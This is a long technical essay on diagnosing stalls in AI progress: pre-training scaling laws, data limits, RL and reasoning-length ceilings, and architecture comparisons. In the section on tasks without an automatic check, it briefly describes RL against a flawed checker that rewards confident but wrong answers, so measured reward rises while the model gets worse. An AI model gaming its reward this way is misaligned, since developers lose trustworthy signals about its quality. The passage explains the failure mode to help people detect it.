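When progress in the models themselves has slowed, the next step is to find out which input has stopped producing gains. Pre-training is the easiest input to examine separately, because researchers have a formula for how far its loss should fall when a developer spends more.

### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

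$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the *irreducible loss*, the error that even a perfect predictor would make because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training data. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

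The DeepMind team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so making both ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute. The formula gives:

| | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 10× the parameters, 10× the data | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
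| 100× the parameters, same data | 0.017 | 0.163 | 1.871 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 0 | 0.163 | 1.853 |

The two penalties together are the reducible part of the loss. For Chinchilla it is about 0.247, and a hundredfold more compute, split evenly between model size and data, halves it to about 0.124. Using the same compute only for a bigger model removes only about a quarter of the reducible loss. With the data fixed, no model, however large, gets below a total loss of about 1.853.

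### Four reasons for gains to stop

Pre-training can stop yielding gains for four different reasons, which call for different responses:

| Cause | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| The loss is near its irreducible part | Larger models with more data barely lower the loss, and the formula predicts this |
| An input has run out | Bigger models trained on the same text stop improving on new text, but adding fresh text still helps |
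| The next step costs more than it returns | Each larger run lowers the loss as predicted, but companies stop ordering larger runs |
| Lower loss no longer buys ability | The loss falls as predicted, but scores on tests with room for improvement stay flat |

A training run whose loss is well above the prediction suggests a problem other than the method, such as a fault in the training software or a bad batch of data.

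The cost of compute will probably stop a company long before the loss gets close to its irreducible level. According to the formula, the first hundredfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.123, the next by 0.061 and the one after that by 0.031. Each step takes a hundred times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by half as much, so the compute needed for a given drop in loss rises about 200-fold.

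### How well researchers know the irreducible loss

The 2022 constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit was

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

They found two causes for the difference. The original paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors instead of adding them. The early stop explained why the reported uncertainty ranges were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

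| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Reducible part for Chinchilla | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible part after 100× more compute | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Lowest loss possible with Chinchilla's data | 1.853 | 1.892 |

The old constants imply that reaching a loss of 1.80 would take about 220 times Chinchilla's compute. The new ones imply that no amount would be enough, but the standard error on the irreducible loss is 0.03, so 1.80 might still be attainable. The advice to grow models and data at the same rate still holds under the new constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that it is robust.

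Better fitting doesn't remove all the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of real training runs and looked for versions of the formula that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method found. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good versions by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Some of this spread occurs because the standard method often misses the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

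A claim that pre-training is close to its irreducible loss therefore needs a range for that loss as well as a best estimate. Someone who has only small training runs can't usefully narrow the range by fitting them more carefully, but a larger run would help more.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these curves never showed good returns. In the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute. The charts seem to show loss falling steadily as compute grows because both axes are logarithmic and the compute axis covers a far wider range than the loss axis.

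Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The compute $C$ needed for an accuracy $a$ is then

$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

so a 10% improvement takes 6.7 times the compute, and doubling the accuracy takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much. Computer scientists would normally call a method with such an exponent impractical. Better algorithms reduce $k$, but in Ord's view they leave the exponent alone. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable returns, and that AI progress looks impressive per year but not per unit of resources.

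The figure of 20 depends on counting all of the loss as inaccuracy, including the part that no model could remove. If only the reducible part counts, the 2022 Chinchilla constants imply that halving it takes 100 times as much compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 6.6. That is still steep, and Ord's main point doesn't depend on the exact number.

The best reply is that a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred decides whether an argument works, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only $0.01 \times \ln 9$, or 0.022.

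DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much data. According to the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.05 lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, so a 2% reduction in loss came with 19% fewer wrong answers.

Ord accepts a version of this reply, agreeing that AI's real-world effects may grow much faster than its technical scores. In that case, a training run that costs a hundred times more can be worth buying if someone can afford it and the resulting model earns enough to fund the next run. The steepness of the curve shows that scaling is expensive, but we can't tell from it when scaling stops being worthwhile.

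### Orion and GPT-4.5

The Obsolete Newsletter collected several news reports from November 2024 that suggested scaling had already stopped working. According to The Information, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff in May that a model in training, code-named Orion, would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who used the finished model said it improved on its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion might be no better at coding and might cost more to run.

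Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He had an interest in this conclusion, because by then he was running a start-up with much less money than its rivals. Executives at the largest companies had the opposite interest. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, highlights a warning from Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl that insiders deserve less trust on this question because of such interests.

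The reports suggested more than one cause. OpenAI employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of high-quality data, and said training on AI-generated text made new models resemble old ones. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, asked whether anyone would really train models that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the reports gave Orion's loss or training compute, so readers couldn't check whether it had fallen short of the formula or only of Altman's expectations.

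OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later withdrew it, most likely because of its cost. The model's gains fitted the scaling laws, and lower loss still improved ability somewhat. But o1, released two months earlier, scored about 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI had found a better use for its chips than running a very large model.

### What laboratories did next

For the next year, OpenAI's progress came mostly from outside pre-training. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on base models from the time of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*. OpenAI has never confirmed this.

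Outsiders got much better evidence on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss, under its other name of log-perplexity, as a measure that all developers could share. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. (These numbers aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, because code is easier to predict than ordinary text.)

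*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later.

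The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 shows that it wasn't close to its floor at the end of 2025, although the data up to then could easily have suggested it was. Capabilities also began to improve faster during the flat years, with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts that acceleration at 90% on its capability index. A flat loss is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in ability, because loss doesn't measure gains from reasoning, as OpenAI acknowledges.

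The graph has several weaknesses, though:

- OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one produces 5% fewer tokens from the same code, each token is harder to predict, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That would hide two years of progress at the slower rate. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for this change.
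- The test set is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement.
- The test set is all code. A developer who put more code into the training data would probably lower this loss without improving the model at much else.
- The horizontal axis is the date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked to see training compute there instead. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company found better methods or just spent more.

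The tokeniser could account for some of the flat stretch but not for the drop two years later. OpenAI's actions also fit a real return to pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model partly to "big bets" on pre-training, and SemiAnalysis reported in the summer of 2026 that the company had solved its pre-training problems and was working on a much larger model, code-named Doug. A more speculative report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), claims that Google's Gemini 3 prompted the return. If so, OpenAI learned from a rival's success that the obstacle was specific to OpenAI and not a limit of pre-training in general.

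Smaller companies are finding gains in pre-training too. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, reports that the company's method matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about half a million dollars. Magic measures loss in bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text and so doesn't depend on the tokeniser. In the formula, better methods lower the two penalties without increasing $N$ or $D$.

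Magic's results also show how hard it is to recognise a floor. Over four runs, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before, the loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194, which are drops of 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. The small final drop might mean that the loss is getting close to a floor, or that the final increase in compute was less than tenfold. A fifth run would do more to settle this than any curve fitted to the first four.

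### How much text is left

The Chinchilla recipe needs data to grow as fast as models do. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the training data that models of various sizes should have:

| Parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 520 billion | 11.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and says that training datasets are already approaching that size. By this estimate, a model trained with the recipe would use up that text at around half a trillion parameters. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) quotes an older Epoch AI forecast that such text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

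The formula also estimates how much a shortage of text would raise the loss. With 10 trillion tokens, the data penalty is 0.094 using the 2022 constants but only 0.037 using the corrected ones. Unlimited extra text of the same kind could lower the loss by at most that amount. The corrected constants therefore make the data limit look less than half as serious, at least for predicting ordinary text. The limit could still matter a lot for rare subjects, which contribute little to the average loss.

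Developers can also look beyond public text. The safety report estimates that images could supply up to $10^{15}$ tokens and video up to $10^{16}$, a hundred and a thousand times the stock of good text. Each of these tokens is less useful, though, because a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph. Another source is the web text that standard filters discard, which is a large portion of what developers collect. *RePro* (2025) trained a model to rewrite web text for pre-training, with rewards for quality and for staying faithful to the original.

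The value of AI-generated text, known as synthetic data, depends mostly on whether someone can check it. If a model just writes more text, that text contains only what the model had already learned, including its mistakes. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how this text usually drifts towards the most typical patterns and loses variety. The problem gets worse when each generation of models trains on the output of the last, a process known as model collapse. This matches the complaint about Orion.

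Checking a model's answers adds information that the model didn't have. A model might solve a hard maths problem in only 5 of 100 attempts, but a program that identifies those 5 can turn them into reliable training examples. Synthetic data therefore extends the supply of training data most easily in mathematics, programming and formal reasoning, where programs can check answers. Researchers are trying to train separate models as checkers for other subjects, but a checker that makes mistakes will let some wrong answers into the data.

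A laboratory can test directly for a data shortage by training two models with equal compute, a larger one on the same text and one of the original size on more text. If only the second clearly improves on unseen text, data is the bottleneck. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models, but the falling loss of OpenAI's models in 2026 suggests that a shortage of text had not yet stopped the company's progress.

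### What lower loss still buys

Pre-training could also lose its value if the loss kept falling but abilities didn't improve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this relationship in about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. Loss figures are rarely public, so they used pre-training compute instead. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute.

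At $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of Ord's figure for GPT-4, the estimated limit was 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on hard maths problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. The limits hardly changed on four of the six tests, but on maths they kept rising, so later models could do better at maths than earlier ones with the same pre-training compute.

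This gives a way to separate the effects of the inputs. If scores rise at a fixed level of compute, something other than the scale of pre-training is improving, such as the data or the post-training. If scores stop rising as compute increases, more scale no longer improves the tested ability with current methods. In the study, base models were already close to the limit on tests of knowledge, but well below it on maths and following instructions. Post-training therefore adds much more to those two skills, though how long it will keep improving them is a separate question.

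The limits come from a sample of mostly open-weight models, and a new training method could exceed them. Zhang and colleagues also used S-shaped curves, which have to level off, so the height at which any curve flattens is weaker evidence than their finding that the limits stayed the same over time.

Some limits might come from the task instead of the model. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's *reliability ceiling* as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve:

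$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If four answers are equally likely and the question rules out two of them, one of the two bits of uncertainty remains and $R^*$ is 0.5. No model, however large, can do better from the question alone.

Majumdar divides the remaining gap into two parts. Extra information can close the first, as when a doctor orders another test or a programmer asks what an ambiguous request means. The second is subjective, as when readers disagree about which poem is better, and no information would settle it. If scores are flat because models lack information, that is a reason to give them better tools and documents rather than to scale up training.

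The same reasoning explains why irreducible loss isn't a limit on ability. Many programs can solve the same problem, so even a perfect model can't predict exactly which one a programmer wrote. Its loss on code would stay above zero even if every program it wrote worked.

Majumdar uses the saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues as evidence for different ceilings. Leading models' scores cluster near perfect on saturated maths tests, but well below perfect on most writing tests. The theory predicts this pattern, but it isn't strong evidence because a temporary stall or inconsistent grading of the writing would also produce it.

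## Finding out whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have stopped paying

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning still produced large gains while OpenAI's pre-training loss was barely moving. Developers can also test these two inputs for a ceiling, but RL requires a different formula, and developers have published much less data on RL.

### Why RL gets an S-curve

Pre-training researchers predict a loss, which falls fastest at the start. RL researchers usually predict a pass rate, the share of problems a model solves, which has to stay between 0 and 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled it as

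$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the RL compute in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling is specific to the model, the training problems and the recipe, so changing any of these can move it.

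At high compute the formula turns into $A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. This is a power law with a limit, much like the pre-training formula with its irreducible loss. The two differ at low compute, where the power law falls towards minus infinity. Anyone who uses it has to discard the early part of a run, and RL runs supply few data points to begin with. Khatri and colleagues tried both curves on their longest run, whose pass rate levelled off near 0.65:

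| Curve | Part of the run used for the fit | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1.00 |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.74 |
| S-curve | Either | 0.645 |

The ceiling matters because the recipe that looks better early can end up worse. Suppose two recipes both start at 0.3. Recipe 1 has $A = 0.6$, $B = 1.5$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$, and recipe 2 has $A = 0.7$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 40{,}000$.

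| GPU-hours | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A developer who compared the two recipes at 10,000 hours would pick recipe 1. The last tenfold increase in compute would then add only 0.01, and the developer might conclude that more RL no longer helps, although recipe 2 would have gained 0.10 from the same increase.

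### What moved the ceiling in ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems. They compared design choices in runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and used it for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They measured progress on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

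| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer answers, up from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating answers and training on them at the same time | Faster, with a similar ceiling |
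| Different ways of rescaling the rewards | Little difference |

The arithmetic problem arose because the chips used to generate the answers and the chips used to train on them calculated slightly different probabilities. A team that hadn't noticed the mismatch could have mistaken a rounding error for a limit of RL.

The effect of each choice depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished version, the ceiling hardly changed, and the removals mostly affected speed. Reverting the loss function, for example, left the ceiling about the same. Several of the fixes probably solve overlapping problems.

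Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 hours of the long run, and the second 50,000 followed it closely. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours also predicted the score at 45,000 well. But each forecast used the early part of the same run and reached only two or three times as far, which is much easier than predicting a large run from separate small ones. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

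Later work makes the ceiling look harder to find. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two curves to 200 steps of training: an S-curve, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The two were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Results for a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while those for a model trained on maths and code bent towards a plateau. Both curves predicted maths scores more reliably than coding or planning scores.

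Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, fitted only the straight line to most of their runs, because a fit can't reliably estimate the ceiling until a run is long enough to level off. A published RL ceiling is therefore much more reliable if the run got close to it.

The choice of score can also create a false plateau. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games and found that the average game score was hard to extrapolate. Ratings on Elo, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, were easier to extrapolate. They counted a win whenever one agent outscored another on the same level. Ratings rose by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in training compute.

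A 224-point lead means winning about 78% of the time, but the average score can be only slightly higher. If a new agent scores one point more than the old one on four levels out of five and one point less on the fifth, its average rises by only 0.6 points. These were small game-playing agents, so the numbers don't apply to language models, but the same check would work on any task with a graded score.

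### The base model's share of the credit

RL starts from a pre-trained model, and a weak one can make it look as though further RL won't help. Shen and colleagues tested this with chess, where it was practical to vary both stages. They pre-trained small models on human games and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model's pre-training loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of RL, and models with more pre-training also improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in maths.

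A developer whose RL gains are fading could run the same RL on a better base model. If the gains return, the original base model was the bottleneck.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model new methods or only makes it use its existing ones more often. If RL adds no new methods, the base model should eventually solve the same problems given enough tries, and its success rate over many tries would be a rough ceiling for RL. Cheng and colleagues gave models 1,024 tries per problem. Most often, the trained model did better on a single try but solved fewer problems within 1,024 tries than the base model. But on the BoxNet task, where the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

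They also looked at how the models solved 240 questions. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method that the base model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence of new methods, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles, RL could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. So RL isn't limited to what a base model usually does, but how far it can go beyond that varies by task.

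### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued in *How well does RL scale* that RL needs a far larger increase in compute than longer reasoning does to produce the same gain. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on a maths competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute.

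The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through RL takes 10,000 times as much compute. (Taken literally, the o1 figures give about 4,300. A later chart for o3, which rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, gives about 7,400.)

Ord also argues that RL helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. A developer pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone asks a question. Ord's preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* concludes that most future gains from RL will require reasoning to grow by further orders of magnitude.

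On this account, scaling up RL looked inexpensive only because developers started with so little of it. When RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by 9%. When the two are equal, multiplying RL compute by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were equal for its Grok 4 model by July 2025. Ord estimates that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL compute, which nobody could afford.

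Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL gains come largely with longer reasoning but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better training recipes can also make the slope steeper. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, an earlier method, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used.

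Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Ord doubts that consumers who pay about $1 a day would ever pay much more than $10, which would rule out a sudden thousandfold increase in reasoning. But at Epoch AI's rates, costs would fall enough in three to just over four years to offset a thousandfold increase. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the cheaper models' abilities.

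Readers of Ord's essay on the forum LessWrong raised two other objections. One reader argued that extra reasoning eventually stops helping any given model, and that RL raises the level at which this happens. On that view, the version of Grok 4 without RL couldn't match the finished model even with 100 times as much reasoning. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that users still have to pay for the reasoning. The other objection was that Ord's explanation for RL's inefficiency, that it gets so little information from each attempt, doesn't account for the shallow slope of its curve. If RL needed a *constant* 10,000 times as much compute, the curve would move sideways on a logarithmic chart without becoming any shallower, so the slope must have some other cause, such as inefficiency that gets worse as training goes on.

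Models can also produce longer answers simply because they are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends measuring a model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. If a model costs $4 to run on a one-hour task and $32 on an eight-hour task, that share stays the same, because the person's charge also rises eightfold. If a new model costs $32 on the one-hour task but gets a better result, its cost advantage over human labour has shrunk, and such increases can't be repeated many times. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable in this sense, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

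Ord's argument about who pays and when is more reliable than the exact exponents. Once RL takes up a large share of training, another tenfold increase in RL compute is expensive whether the slope is Ord's or twice as steep.

### The slowdown predicted for 2026

If RL could no longer be scaled up with little extra compute, progress should have slowed. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord predicted a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. Other forecasters expected the doubling time of METR's time horizons to lengthen from about three and a half months back to seven in 2026 or 2027, as RL took up more of the compute.

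METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, shows no such slowdown. That estimate is better evidence than the slower 7.7-month doubling time implied by METR's separate figures for Opus 4.6 in February and the best public models in November, because the November tasks were harder and the February figure was very imprecise. The predictions for 2027 are still unresolved.

The steady pace doesn't show that RL remained as effective, either, because OpenAI's renewed gains from pre-training could have made up for smaller gains from RL. Ord had expected companies to return to pre-training. To separate the effect of RL from that of pre-training, a laboratory could train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL and test them with the same token limit. It could then raise the limit to see how much of the gain depends on longer reasoning.

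### A statistical definition of a plateau

Longer reasoning has its own limits. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents search, coding and other tasks with increasing budgets, measured in tokens of accumulated text. If an agent tried to stop early, the software prompted it to keep working.

For each task $i$, they estimate the chance of success $\hat p_{i,k}$ at budget $c_k$, and calculate the gain from moving to the next budget:

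$$d_i^{(k)} = \hat p_{i,k+1} - \hat p_{i,k}$$

They average these gains over the $n$ tasks tested, out of $N$ in the whole benchmark, and subtract a margin for chance:

$$C_k = \bar d^{(k)} - 1.645\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard error of the average gain, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the tasks. The square root shrinks the margin when the sample covers much of the benchmark. If $C_k$ is above zero, the gain is statistically significant at the 5% level. The plateau is the budget $c_{k^*}$, where

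$$k^* = \max\{k : C_k > 0\} + 1$$

The plateau is the budget reached by the last increase that produced a significant gain. It is the smallest budget tested if no increase produced one, and it lies beyond the range tested if every increase did.

Li, Ming and colleagues applied this to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks, with budgets of 64,000, 80,000, 96,000, 112,000 and 128,000 tokens. The first three increases produced significant gains. For the fourth, to 128,000 tokens, $C_k$ was −0.045, so the plateau was at 112,000 tokens.

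That result shows only that they couldn't confirm a gain beyond 112,000 tokens. They ran each task once per budget. If 10% of the tasks had different results at two budgets, the margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points, and the test would miss any smaller gain. The last step also raised the budget by only 14%, compared with 25% for the first, so it should have helped less even without a plateau. Raising the budget by the same ratio each time would avoid this problem.

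The definition can also place a plateau at too high a token budget, because one lucky result at a high budget is enough to move it. Even if extra tokens never helped, four independent comparisons would produce at least one "significant" gain 19% of the time. Anyone using the definition should rerun the last significant step before relying on it.

Across five models and four kinds of task, scores usually rose at first as the agents' budgets grew, then levelled off or fell. Agents sometimes lost correct answers they had found with a smaller budget. Having the agent summarise its progress, or giving it feedback from GPT-5, didn't remove the plateau, although the feedback raised the scores.

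McFadyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores were still rising at millions of tokens, especially for newer models. Li, Ming and colleagues tested agents from 2025, so the plateaus they found probably reflect those models and the software around them more than a general limit on reasoning.

### Thinking longer or starting again

Even when extra reasoning still helps, it may not be the best use of the compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares extra reasoning with making independent attempts and keeping the best one, a method that gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute.

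The figure comes from comparing ten attempts by an agent with one attempt by the same agent. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins 10 times out of 11, which is 10-to-1 odds, or 400 Elo points. An agent that gains less than this from thinking ten times longer would have done better to make ten separate attempts.

Keeping the best attempt requires some way to recognise it. When Li, Ming and colleagues raised the number of attempts per task from one to four, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt rose by roughly half. But the agents often failed to pick out the correct attempt, and GPT-5 was generally a worse judge than the agents.

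### Tasks without an automatic check

The same difficulty affects RL on essays, research plans and other work that only a person or another AI model can check. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review of the field, lists the quality of the checker and the training data among the factors that can change RL's ceiling. It lists the design of the loss function among the factors that mainly affect speed, but the choice of loss changed the ceiling in some of Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

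The harm from a faulty checker depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose it accepts 80% of good answers and a random 20% of bad ones. Good answers still earn four times as much reward on average, so training goes in the right direction, only more slowly. But if the checker accepts every bad answer that sounds confident and cites sources, those answers earn more than good ones. More RL then makes the model worse while its measured reward goes up.

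Developers could instead hope that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, but the results so far are mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every task. Most of the tasks outside maths also had checkable answers, so the study provides little evidence about work that depends on judgement.

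Ord argues that benchmarks have become less representative of models' other abilities in the RL era, because companies train most heavily on the abilities they care about and can check. METR found that models have become better at designing AI evaluations, so progress on judgement hasn't stopped, but the finding doesn't show whether RL is the cause.

A developer can look for a plateau in this kind of work by saving copies of a model at several points during RL and having experts grade each copy's answers without knowing which copy wrote them. If the automatic reward keeps rising while the experts' grades stay flat, the checker that assigns the reward is the first thing to replace. If the grades start rising again with a better checker, RL had not reached its ceiling on that task.

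## Comparing a stalled architecture with its rivals

If more data, more RL and longer reasoning all fail to restart progress, the obstacle may be the network's *architecture*, the layout of its computation. Most language models today are transformers, which use *attention* to compare each token with all the earlier ones and combine information from the most relevant. The amount of computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. The main older design, the *recurrent network*, processes one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

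A developer can test whether a rival has overtaken an architecture by training both under the same conditions. The comparison needs to cover more than one scale, because a design that does better at a small scale can fall behind at a larger one.

### Matching compute, data and tuning

The usual method comes from the Chinchilla study:

1. Choose a compute budget and train several sizes of each design with it. Give the smaller models more text, so that every run costs the same.
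2. Plot loss against model size and fit a curve. Its lowest point is the best loss the design can reach on that budget.
3. Repeat with larger budgets and fit a power law to the lowest points.
4. Work out how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is the *compute multiple*.

Developers often estimate compute as six operations per parameter per token. This leaves out the operations that compare tokens with each other, so it makes transformers look more efficient than they are on long texts. A fair comparison also requires both designs to use the same text and tokeniser, which both affect the loss.

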